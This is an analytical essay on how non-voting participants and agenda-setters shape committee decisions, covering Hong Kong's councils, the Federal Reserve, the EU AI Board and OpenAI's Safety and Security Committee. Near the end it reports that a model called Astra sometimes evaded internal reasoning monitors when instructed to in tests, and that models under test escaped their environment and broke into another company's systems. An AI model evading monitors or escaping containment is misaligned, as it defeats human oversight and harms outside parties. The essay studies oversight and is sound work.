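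In February 2012 the President, Jasper Tsang, left one such decision to his deputy, Miriam Lau. A member wanted a debate on the Chief Executive's duty to keep the coming election for his successor fair, and Tsang had said publicly that he might be a candidate. Lau allowed the debate, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's procedural manual, *Conduct of business in the Council*. Tsang then decided not to stand and presided over the debate himself. He had recused himself from setting the agenda, which may matter more than recusal from a vote when the person does not vote anyway.

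A later President used procedure to advance a government bill. The House Committee, which prepares the council's business, had gone more than six months without electing a chair while an opposition member, Dennis Kwok, presided over the election. In May 2020 President Andrew Leung put another member in charge under Rule 92, which lets the President decide procedure for matters the rules don't cover. The committee soon had a chair, and the council passed a bill on respect for the national anthem on 4 June. Leung defended his decision in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Legislative Council Annual Report 2019-2020* as a response to a problem that the rules "do not contemplate".

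Neither Kwok's delay nor Leung's response required a vote on the bill. The government's supporters had a majority and would probably have passed it whenever it came to a vote, so the dispute was mostly about timing. But timing mattered because the council's term was due to end that year, and unfinished bills lapse at the end of a term.

### When a neutral President counts against a motion

By convention the President abstains to stay neutral, although no rule bars the President from voting. Before 1997 the President had a tie-break vote. A tie-break vote is now unnecessary because a motion fails unless more than half of the members present vote for it.

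The President counts as present. Suppose all 90 members attend, 45 vote for a government bill, 44 vote against and the President abstains. The bill fails because 45 is only half of 90. If the count left out the President, the bill would pass by 45 votes to 44. The President's abstention has the same effect as a vote against, whatever the President thinks of the bill. The Supreme Court of the Philippines avoided this result in Antique by leaving out the presiding officer when calculating the majority.

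Under Annex II of the Basic Law, a government proposal in Hong Kong's Legislative Council needs one majority. A member's proposal needs a majority in each of two groups, as the council's *How Do Members Vote* explains. One group is the 40 members chosen by the Election Committee, a body of about 1,500 people. The other is the 30 members from functional constituencies, which mostly represent professions and business sectors, and the 20 members the public elects directly.

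| Decision | Votes needed if all 90 attend | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill or motion | 46 | Same as a vote against |
| Member's bill or motion | 21 of the 40 and 26 of the 50 | Same as a vote against in the member's own group |
| Ordinary decision in a committee of the council | More votes for than against | None |

A member's motion can therefore fail with 70 votes in favour and none against if all 50 members of the larger group support it but 20 of the 40 Election Committee members abstain. A government motion with the same support would pass.

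Until 2021 the two groups were the functional constituencies and the directly elected members. The South China Morning Post's *Split voting and abstentions kill record number Legco proposals* reported that abstentions could already defeat a member's motion that had more votes for than against. In 2013 the legislator Charles Mok moved to use the council's powers to investigate the television licences. Directly elected members supported the motion, but functional constituency members voted it down. The split vote stopped the legislature from obtaining an account of a decision that the Executive Council had discussed in private.

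### The vote on electoral reform in June 2015

On 18 June 2015 the Legislative Council voted on a government plan to let the public elect the Chief Executive. A nominating committee of 1,200 members would first have chosen the two or three candidates. If the plan failed, an Election Committee of the same size would continue to choose the Chief Executive. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had fixed the main terms of the plan in August 2014, so even the Hong Kong government had limited room to change it.

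The plan needed the support of two thirds of all 70 members, or 47 votes. It received eight, with 28 against. Most of the government's supporters had walked out just before the vote, hoping to delay it until an absent colleague arrived. Jasper Tsang, who was still President, went ahead with the vote but did not take part. The 36 members who voted met the quorum of 35 without him.

Tsang's vote could not have saved the plan. Even if he and every other member who did not vote against it had voted in favour, it would have had only 42 votes, five too few. The walkout did not cause the defeat, though it made it look worse.

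Like the agenda-setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the government offered one plan against an unattractive default, and it still lost. The 28 opponents either preferred the existing system to this plan or thought that accepting the plan would make a better one less likely later.

### District officers and rural committee chairmen

Two kinds of people sit on District Councils because they hold another office. The chairmen of rural committees, which represent villages, are ex officio members in districts with such committees. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *District Councils (Amendment) Ordinance 2023* (2023) made the District Officer, a civil servant who runs the government's local office, the chairman of each District Council from January 2024.

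These District Officers do have a vote. The Kwai Tsing District Council's *Standing Orders* (2024) cite section 67 of the District Councils Ordinance, which gives the chair both an ordinary vote and a tie-break vote. If 15 members vote for a motion and 16 vote against, the District Officer, as chair, can create a tie with the first vote and pass the motion with the second. The Philippine Supreme Court stopped the vice mayor of Naga City from creating a tie and then breaking it in this way.

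| | Rural committee chairman | District Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One | One, plus a tie-break vote |
| Counts towards the quorum | Yes | No |
| Agenda | May submit items, normally ten working days ahead | Approves or refuses items |
| Motions | May propose them with a seconder | Approves them and may withdraw any of them |
| Standing orders | Must follow them | Makes, amends and interprets them |

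The District Officer also appoints the council's secretary, its committees and their chairs. Members may discuss only items that the chair of the meeting has approved. Once a meeting has reached a conclusion on a subject, nobody may propose discussing it again for six months without the chair's consent. Members cannot change these rules, because the District Officer makes them. The Hong Kong District Councils' *District Council Standing Orders* page shows that the chair has the same power over the rules in Kwun Tong.

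The standing orders from Hong Kong District Councils (2020) also required the council's chairman to approve the agenda and keep it within the council's legal functions, but members elected that chairman. If the chairman and vice chairman were both absent, the District Officer presided only until members chose a temporary replacement. Under an older law on the District Boards, which preceded these councils, a District Officer who presided over the election of a chairman had no vote. The reform kept the earlier test of what belonged on the agenda but had a government official apply it instead of an elected chairman.

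### Agenda powers and the choice of members

Agenda powers make little difference if the members would have agreed with the government anyway. In 2015 the public directly elected 35 of the Legislative Council's 70 members. Since 2021 it has elected 20 of 90, and a committee appointed by the Chief Executive has vetted all candidates. In 2024 the council's Finance Committee approved all 58 financial proposals it considered, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook. In July 2026 the Chief Executive, John Lee, called the legislature a "partner in reform", as Xinhua's *HKSAR govt, LegCo work as team to solve public issues* (2026) reported.

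Articles 72 and 74 did not change between 2015 and 2024, so they cannot explain why the government lost its most important vote in 2015 but seldom lost in the later period. The change in who could become a member more likely explains the difference. The 2021 changes also let the Standing Committee in Beijing amend how the Chief Executive is chosen without a vote in the Legislative Council, so members would not get another chance to reject a plan like the one in 2015.

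Even this legislature sometimes rejects bills that the government puts on its agenda. In September 2025 it rejected a bill to register same-sex partnerships, although the responsible minister had lobbied for it. Kong reported in *Urgent matter stopped me voting same-sex rights bill* that one legislator who also sat on the Executive Council had missed the vote.

The effects are harder to separate in the District Councils, because the 2023 reform changed the chair and the membership together. In 2019 the public elected nearly all the members, and opposition candidates won control of 17 of the 18 councils. The public now elects 88 of 470 members, and every candidate must pass an eligibility review. A District Officer chairing the 2019 councils would have needed to use the power to refuse motions far more often than one chairing the present councils.

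## Evidence from committees with non-voting participants

The disputes in Philippine and Hong Kong councils cannot show how much influence a person loses by having no vote. Comparing voters with non-voters usually can't show this either, because the two groups tend to differ in rank and knowledge. A better test would compare the same person in the same office in years with and without a vote. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee has had participants who vote only in some years since 1943.

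### Rotating votes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main US interest rate at eight regular meetings a year. It has twelve votes when every seat is filled. The seven governors in Washington and the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York always have one each. The other eleven regional banks are divided into four groups, and one vote rotates yearly among the bank presidents in each group, so each president votes every second or third year. Presidents without a vote still attend, join the discussion and say what they think the rate should be.

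The order of rotation is fixed, so a president's turn to vote doesn't depend on their opinions or the state of the economy. *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions* (Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, 2022) uses this to test whether presidents without a vote argue harder to make up for it, or argue less because their arguments are less likely to succeed.

The two predictions differ on whether a speech has more influence when the president has a vote or when they do not. A speech is worth giving if Δp × V is greater than c, where Δp is how much the speech raises the chance of the decision the president wants, V is how much that decision matters to the president, and c is the effort of preparing the speech. Suppose c is 0.5 and V is 10. If a speech adds six percentage points to the chance when the president has a vote and four when they do not, it is worth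 0.6 in a voting year and 0.4 in the others, so the president speaks only in the voting year. If the two effects are swapped, the president speaks only in the other years. Either way, the effect should be clearest when a lot is at stake for the president's district.

Ehrmann and colleagues measured the stakes by the gap between district and national unemployment rates. They studied the transcripts of 160 meetings from 1994 to 2013 and 875 speeches on monetary policy that the rotating presidents gave between meetings. They judged tone by counting negative words.

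| What presidents did | Years with a vote | Years without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gave at least one speech between two meetings | 34.1% of the time | 33.6% of the time |
| Increase in the probability of a speech when the unemployment gap widens by one point | 8.6% | 6.5%, not statistically significant |
| Extra negative words per 100 in speeches for each point of local unemployment | 0.27 | 0.11, not statistically significant |
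| Extra negative words per 100 in their first remarks at a meeting for each point of local unemployment | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Presidents spoke in public about equally often with and without a vote. When they had a vote, their speeches followed conditions in their own district more closely, which supports the second prediction. This difference was larger after meetings at which someone dissented. After those meetings, each percentage point of local unemployment added 0.43 negative words per 100 to the speeches of presidents with a vote, compared with 0.13 for presidents without one.

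These effects are modest, and the evidence from inside the meetings is weaker than the evidence from speeches. The difference in first remarks is significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears when all of a president's remarks are counted together. Voting status had hardly any measurable effect on how long presidents talked. The study also had no data on private phone calls, where a president without a vote might well lobby more.

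Bond markets reacted more to speeches by presidents who had no vote. On days with a single speech, the three-month Treasury yield moved by an average of 2.3 hundredths of a percentage point, and by about 0.6 hundredths less if the speaker had a vote that year. Ehrmann and colleagues attribute this gap to speeches in voting years containing more about the speaker's district, which matters less to national markets. The evidence for the gap is fairly weak in the main sample of 585 speeches and somewhat stronger when the sample is extended to 2018. A larger market reaction does not show that a president had more influence on the committee.

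Earlier research, which Ehrmann and colleagues summarise, is more mixed. Ellen Meade found that presidents without a vote voiced more disagreement with the interest-rate proposals of Alan Greenspan, the chair from 1987 to 2006, than presidents with one. Peter Tillmann found that non-voters who favoured higher rates forecast too much inflation and those who favoured lower rates forecast too little, while voters' forecasts stayed close to the consensus. Bernd Hayo and Matthias Neuenkirch found that only non-voters' speeches responded to the outlook for their districts. These studies compared different presidents rather than the same president in different years, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the vote itself. Still, Meade's and Tillmann's results suggest that people without a vote may feel freer to disagree.

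### Whether the vote changes the decision

A president may argue differently without a vote and still have the same effect on the result. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and recorded the interest rate that each participant wanted. They then estimated how closely the committee's decision followed each person's wishes. An estimate of 1 would mean that when a person wanted the rate one point higher, the committee raised it by one point.

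The value was above 0.8 for the chair, about half that for the other governors, and lower still for the regional presidents. It was lowest for presidents without a vote, but the difference between them and presidents with a vote was small and not statistically significant. Being the chair therefore made a very large difference to the outcome, while having a vote made little measurable difference among the regional presidents.

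Over 80% of participants' references to one another were to voting members, who make up only 63% of a full meeting. But they mentioned the chairs most, and chairs always vote, so this doesn't show that participants ignored presidents who lacked a vote.

Members who cast dissenting votes also seem to have lost influence afterwards. For each dissent in the previous four meetings, the committee's decisions followed that member's wishes almost 20% less closely. Howes and colleagues suggest that the chair may have punished dissenters, or that members dissent when they can already see the committee moving away from them. If the chair does punish dissenting votes, a president without a vote escapes the punishment, because they can object only in the discussion. That could help explain why Meade found non-voters more outspoken.

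All of these estimates depend on what people said they wanted, which they can adjust to fit what they expect to happen. In the 1970s, members named targets closer to the chair's when he made his recommendation early in the meeting. Part of the chair's apparent influence over the decision is probably influence over what the others were prepared to ask for.

### How much the chair decides

The best-known estimates of a chair's weight concern Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004), in *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, worked out the interest rate each member wanted during those years and found that Burns had disproportionate influence. In a book the following year, they put his weight at roughly 40% to 50%, compared with about 8% if all twelve votes had counted equally. The other members together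 still had at least as much weight as he did.

Burns's large weight could have come from imposing his view, using his control of the proposal, or looking for a rate that most members could accept. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) turned such possibilities into four models and compared them with actual interest-rate decisions.

To see how the models differ, suppose the chair wants a rate of 5%, the middle member wants 4%, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to the one they want. Under simple majority rule the committee always chooses 4%, and a dictatorial chair always chooses 5%. An agenda-setting chair makes one proposal that the members can only accept or reject, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Under consensus, the rate changes only if both the chair and the middle member agree.

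| Current rate | Simple majority | Dictatorial chair | Agenda-setting chair | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4.5% | 4% | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3.5% | 4% | 5% | Just under 4.5% | 4% |
| 3% | 4% | 5% | Just under 5% | 4% |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom two rows, where both people want a higher rate. The agenda-setting chair can use the middle member's dislike of the current rate to push the increase past 4%. Under consensus the increase stops at 4%, because the middle member will not agree to more.

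Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested four models on five central banks, including the Federal Reserve, and the consensus model fitted each bank's decisions best. The agenda-setting model, which did well on Oregon's school budgets, did worse here. This is probably because Oregon's voters could only say yes or no, while members of a rate-setting committee can propose something else.

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia later examined that explanation in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (2020). They modelled a chair who makes the first proposal and a middle member who, if the committee rejects it, has some chance of making a counter-proposal. The chair has all the power of Romer and Rosenthal's setter if that chance is zero, and the results match the consensus column if it is moderate. The moderate version fitted data from 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008 better than a model with a dictatorial chair,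 both over the whole period and under each of the five chairs. The economists estimated the model from the decisions and the economic data available at the time, so they did not have to rely on what members said they wanted.

This helps explain why the FOMC always approves the chair's proposal. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that the proposal passes because the chair designs it to pass. *The Role of the Chairman*, a study of monetary policy committees, notes that a chair avoids proposals that lack a clear majority, since a defeat could damage the credibility of both the chair and the committee. The high value that Howes and colleagues found for the chair may therefore include concessions the chair made before speaking.

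The decisions alone can't show whether a chair wanted higher or lower rates than the middle member, because both cases can produce the same series of rates. They also can't show whether consensus comes from the threat of counter-proposals or from an unwritten rule that a bare majority is not enough. The source of consensus matters for somebody without a vote, because members who are merely counting votes can ignore a non-voter, while a group that wants general agreement has some reason to answer the objections of everyone in the room.

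### The European Union's AI Board

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, attends the European Artificial Intelligence Board without a vote, but has much more control over procedure than a regional bank president does. The EU's AI Act created the Board to advise the Commission and the member states on applying the law. The Board does not approve or block the release of models. Each of the 27 member states has one representative and one vote.

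According to the text published by the European Commission, Article 65 of the Act requires the chair of the European AI Board to be a member state's representative, but makes the AI Office the board's secretariat and has it prepare the agenda. *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) sets out these arrangements in more detail.

| Step | What the AI Office does | What the members can do |
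|---|---|---|
| Calling a meeting | Convenes it in consultation with the chair | The chair or a majority of members can require one |
| Agenda | Drafts it with the chair | Three states can ask for an item, with reasons, and the Board can change the agenda when the meeting opens |
| Papers | Sends them at least seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases | The chair must approve the shorter period |
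| Sub-groups | Chairs them and proposes their terms of reference | The Board adopts the terms, and a sub-group can elect a co-chair |
| Minutes | Drafts them under the chair's responsibility | Members can request changes |

The right to request an agenda item is a useful check on gatekeeping because only three of the 27 states need to ask. But the rules provide only that the AI Office "should" add the item, and members can't request an item on an issue they don't know about. Seven days is also a short time for a national official to read a technical document and consult colleagues at home.

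A proposal that would fail at a meeting can pass in a written vote. A formal vote at a meeting requires a majority of all members, which is 14, while a written vote counts members who do not reply in time as agreeing. Suppose eight states support a proposal, nine oppose it and ten have no opinion. It fails at a meeting with only eight votes, but passes in a written vote with 18 if the ten states with no opinion stay silent. The chair and the AI Office may propose a written vote, and it takes 14 members to insist on a meeting instead, so the nine opponents would need five others to join them.

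Nothing suggests that the AI Office has used the rules in this way. The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 24 March 2025, records every decision as a consensus. The AI Office's influence is easier to see in the order of speaking. On each of the six substantive items, the Polish chair introduced the subject, the Commission or its AI Office gave a presentation, and then the members commented. Several members asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, which suggests they felt some documents reached them too late for them to have much influence.

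Members also put items on the agenda. They agreed to discuss technical standards at the next meeting, and the Board approved one representative's proposal for a new sub-group to review its rules. Another member raised the question of how detailed the minutes should be. The Board decided that members who want their position on record must say so while speaking. Otherwise, the AI Office's draft minutes might mention only what "several" members thought.

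During the review of the rules, the members considered electing a chair for a longer term instead of rotating the position among member states every six months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that the first election could take place that December. Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the plan had stalled because the states could not agree on the changes. A chair who leaves after six months probably depends heavily on a secretariat that stays. Two thirds of the members can change the rules, but they cannot take the agenda away from the AI Office, because the Act assigns it that task. They therefore have less control than Cebu City's councillors, who rewrote their chair's powers, but more than Hong Kong's legislators, who cannot do so.

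Later meetings had a wider range of speakers. According to the European Commission, in March 2026 the leaders of the working groups on a code of practice for labelling AI-generated content presented their second draft, and Cyprus reported on negotiations to amend the AI Act. The draft included contributions member states had sent through the Board. The Commission lists dates for ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, more than the required two a year.

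The minutes do not record participants' preferences before the meeting, so nobody can repeat Howes and colleagues' analysis of the FOMC for the AI Board. The minutes show that a body without a vote can prepare nearly everything a committee discusses, but not that the members would have reached different conclusions with another secretariat.

### From interest rates to model releases

The older Federal Reserve transcripts are the closest match to a release committee, because participants had no reason to think their words would become public. In those meetings, regional presidents without a vote had about as much effect as those with one. This is some evidence that a non-voting seat on a release committee could be worth nearly as much as a voting one, at least if the committee works by consensus and someone else leads it.

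However, regional presidents have advantages that many non-voting participants lack. Each runs a bank with its own staff and information about the local economy, so they can check what they hear at the meeting. They will also have a vote again within two years or so, which gives colleagues a reason to take them seriously in the meantime. A board observer at an AI company may never get a vote and may know only what the company chooses to provide.

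AI release decisions can also be harder to reverse than the FOMC's. The FOMC can usually correct a mistake at its next meeting, about six weeks later, and a Reserve Bank president who loses the argument can try again with new data. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, so a non-voting participant who persuades the committee after that kind of release may achieve nothing.

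The effect of secrecy on what participants say is also unclear. Meade found that once FOMC participants knew their transcripts would become public, voting Reserve Bank presidents became less willing to voice disagreement and non-voting presidents became more willing. If release committees work the same way, secret discussions might make voting members franker and non-voting members more cautious.

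Nobody outside the companies can currently test any of this. Even with full access, researchers would have few decisions to study. A committee that made ten release decisions a year would need almost 27 years to match the 268 meetings in Howes and colleagues' sample. Even that sample was not enough to separate the influence of presidents who had a vote from that of presidents who did not.

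## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its board observers

When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and the chief executive was a member. By the end of October 2025, he had left, and OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could stop a release. The committee can now overrule the company's managers, but it still gets much of its information from them.

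### From advice to approval

The first committee had four directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five managers also sat on it, the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and advise the full board. Six of the nine people on it, Altman and the five managers, therefore helped run the work they were reviewing. OpenAI did not specify whether the managers could vote, though this mattered less while the committee could only give advice.

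Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Zico Kolter followed in August, when OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to the board. On 16 September OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was no longer a member and that the committee had gained the authority to delay launches. Managers would no longer sit on the committee but would brief it.

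Altman kept some formal say over launches because he was still a director, and OpenAI's September announcement gave oversight of launches to the committee "along with the full board". In February 2025 OpenAI described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own, without mentioning the full board, but this may have been a shorter description of the same arrangement.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

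Five paragraphs of the California Attorney General's agreement, dated 27 October 2025, directly concern the committee's independence and powers. The table summarises them and gives the verdicts that the campaign Not For Private Gain reached in early September 2026.

| Paragraph | What OpenAI promised | Campaign's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the company's board considers only the mission | Potentially noncompliant |
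| 9 | The SSC stays in the nonprofit and has an approval right over the company's actions relating to safety and security | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | The SSC's chair is not a company director but may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it | Compliant |
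| 14 | Within a year, at least one more Foundation director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |

The mission in paragraph 8 is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If delaying a release by a month would make it safer but cost the company $50 million, the company's directors are not allowed to weigh the stockholders' loss against safety. A director can still support the earlier release for the sake of the mission, however, if they believe that people would benefit from having the model sooner. Not For Private Gain based its verdict on a series of safety incidents, which cast doubt on the company's priorities but do not show what the directors considered.

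An approval right means that an action may not go ahead without a body's consent. Paragraph 9 provides for one, "consistent with current practice", through a contract between the company and the Foundation. The committee therefore seems to have had something close to a veto before the restructuring. Paragraph 11 adds the power to halt a release.

A deadlocked committee can neither consent to a release nor halt one, so the contract should specify whether the company must ask before each release and whether it may treat silence as consent. OpenAI agreed to give the contract to the California Attorney General, but according to Not For Private Gain, it had told the public nothing about the terms by September 2026.

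Paragraph 11 also works somewhat like the right to amend that removes the setter's advantage in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Suppose managers propose to release a model with one safeguard, and most of the committee would prefer two but would accept one rather than block the model. If members could only approve or reject the proposal, they would approve it with one safeguard. Because the committee can require further safeguards, it can insist on the second. The managers still have an advantage if only they can tell the committee whether a second safeguard is feasible and how long it would take.

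Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained very similar promises, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also promised to give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and to notify Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance.

### Two observers on the company's board

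Kolter attends the company's board meetings because he chairs the SSC. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC, and made him another non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests.

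Paragraph 10 guarantees observation rights to the committee's chair, whoever that is, but does not mention other members. OpenAI could therefore presumably end Christiano's observer role without violating that paragraph.

His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. It clearly fits Delaware's version of the promise, which requires at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's version says "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". It seems strained to read "current" as meaning already on the board in October 2025, which would exclude a newcomer, because the promise is about who would be serving a year later.

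Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at roughly 15% over three years. He also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders will find it hard to judge the committee by that standard while they know so little about its decisions.

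According to Not For Private Gain, the other three members named in 2024, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, are also directors of the company. They can therefore vote at company board meetings, while Kolter and Christiano can only observe. All five can presumably vote in committee meetings.

Someone who sits on both boards may have to review, as a committee member, a launch plan they supported as a company director, and may be reluctant to reverse course. Paragraph 8 reduces this conflict by making the mission the only test on safety and security matters, and OpenAI also promised annual training for directors with seats on both boards. Kolter and Christiano do not have this conflict because they have no vote in the company.

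They probably give up little influence over releases in exchange. The chief executive or a designee makes the release decision, so the company's board may never vote on a particular model. An observer can, however, get early warning of a launch. For example, a discussion of next quarter's revenue might reveal a launch date months before the committee receives a safety report, while there is still time to ask for more tests.

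Paragraph 10 entitles the chair to whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives about the safety and security of AI. But he is entitled only to what reaches the board. If an executive doesn't pass a safety researcher's warning on to the directors, the chair doesn't get it either.

### Managers without a vote on the committee

Unlike Kolter, the company's managers have no vote on the SSC, but they prepare most of its business. Altman has the most influence of this kind. As chief executive, he or his designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews safety evidence, and decides whether to accept its recommendations. He also heads the leadership that briefs the SSC, and he has a vote on the Foundation's board, of which the SSC is a committee.

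Board committees rely on managers for information, and OpenAI's managers would presumably know more about a new model than part-time directors however the committee was set up. The SSC can refuse consent until it is satisfied. In September 2024 OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on current and future models, including monitoring after release. A committee that sees several reports in a row has a better chance of noticing when a test has been dropped or a standard has changed.

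The managers exert influence well before any briefing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a new or updated deployment if the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but somebody must first notice that a case is unclear and refer it. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a model might cause severe harm and so determine what staff test for.

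Whole categories of risk can drop out of the process this way. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI continued to study persuasion and to restrict political uses of its products. But a committee member who relied on reports written under the framework would no longer find persuasion in them, and would have to know to ask about it.

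### How Astra reached release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra. This is the framework's highest level, and it requires safeguards even while a model is still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the protections, and concluded that they were now good enough. It released Astra on 3 September.

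The next table lists the steps OpenAI's rules provide for and what is missing from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

| Step | Who controls it | Missing from the two announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and write the reports | Company staff | The internal reports themselves |
| Judge the danger level and the safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Its recommendation and any disagreement |
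| Decide to release | Chief executive or a designee | Who decided, and when |
| Brief the SSC | Company leadership | When this happened and what members received |
| Consent, add conditions or halt | SSC | Whether it voted, and on what question |

Neither announcement mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC. Both bodies may still have been involved, because OpenAI wrote the announcements mainly to explain the model and its safeguards.

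The timing raises a question about agenda control. On 1 September OpenAI told the public that the safeguards were sufficient and that it planned to make Astra available soon. Unless the SSC had already consented, its members had to consider a launch that customers were already expecting, and refusing would have publicly contradicted the company.

OpenAI did publish some unfavorable results about Astra. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote there, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to in tests. OpenAI also reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. Readers can therefore judge some of the evidence, but they cannot see how the committee weighed it.

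The standard for that judgement was also unfinished. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model with critical cyber capability until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising Astra's protections instead. OpenAI had paused some of the work and announced both new safeguards and the coming update, so it did not simply ignore the rule. But managers have more influence over the committee's decision when they write the standard while preparing the release than when they must meet an existing one.

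The committee's own role in setting such standards is unclear. In September 2024 OpenAI planned an integrated safety framework that the SSC would approve. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI's legal department oversees that document's update process and determines which updates it needs. Material updates go to the SSC "for oversight", which does not necessarily mean that the SSC must approve them. The two frameworks are different documents, so the SSC may still approve the main safety standards.

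### Kolter's testimony about delays

On 12 May 2026, Kolter told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had also caused delays. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is evidence about a committee with power over releases, not about his role as an observer. Suppose the company plans to launch a model on Monday, and on Friday the SSC asks for test results that will take two weeks to produce. If the company needs the committee's consent, the launch has to wait for the results, even though nobody has voted for a delay. If Kolter asked for the same results as an observer at a company board meeting, the directors could promise to send them later and launch on Monday. To delay the launch, he would have to take the matter to the SSC.

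The observer seat may still have helped him decide what to ask. His published testimony contains no case in which he objected at a company board meeting and the directors changed their plans even though there was no prospect of the SSC acting. Such a case would be evidence that the seat itself gave him influence.

The SSC's two formal requests are hard to interpret because the testimony doesn't give the number of models the committee reviewed. The quoted passages also don't identify the models, the length of the delays or the safety problems. They don't show whether the delays came before or after the October 2025 agreements, though the committee had held the power to delay releases since September 2024.

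A committee that makes few formal requests may still be strong. If managers expect a refusal, they will fix or withdraw a model before the final review, much as the Federal Reserve's chair avoids proposing interest rates that the other members would reject. Managers' lack of pushback is harder to interpret. They may have respected the committee's judgement, or the delays it requested may have mattered little to them.

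Kolter had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, and OpenAI called him as a witness. But he testified under oath about specific actions, and Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, accepted his account as evidence that the company was honouring paragraph 11.

### The criticisms of September 2026

Not For Private Gain made three main complaints about the SSC's work: OpenAI had not publicly defined the committee's scope, the committee had no known staff of its own, and nobody outside knew what managers had told it before a serious incident that summer.

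Both the mission-only duty and the approval right apply to matters of "safety and security", so whoever classifies a decision can affect which rules apply to it and whether the committee sees it. For example, Not For Private Gain asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A manager might treat such a contract as an ordinary sale, while a committee member might consider it a security matter. The California agreement gives some guidance by extending the committee's oversight to safety processes in both the development and the deployment of models. The details are in the contract and in a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, both of which the campaign asked OpenAI to publish.

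The complaint about staff rests on weaker evidence. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any Foundation employee worked on overseeing the company. The committee may have had help that OpenAI did not announce. Company employees can also assist it, but an employee who helps the committee question a release may be questioning their own manager's work.

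Paragraph 13 of the California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage of staff would therefore be partly the Foundation's own responsibility, but most of the people who would have to demand more staff are also directors of the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so this is only slight evidence of how he sees the Foundation's oversight.

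The third complaint concerns an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation. This gave the committee a role after the event, but did not answer the campaign's question about whether managers had told the committee of earlier warning signs. A right to approve releases is of little use against a danger that arises during testing, unless someone tells the committee in time or the company also needs its consent for tests.

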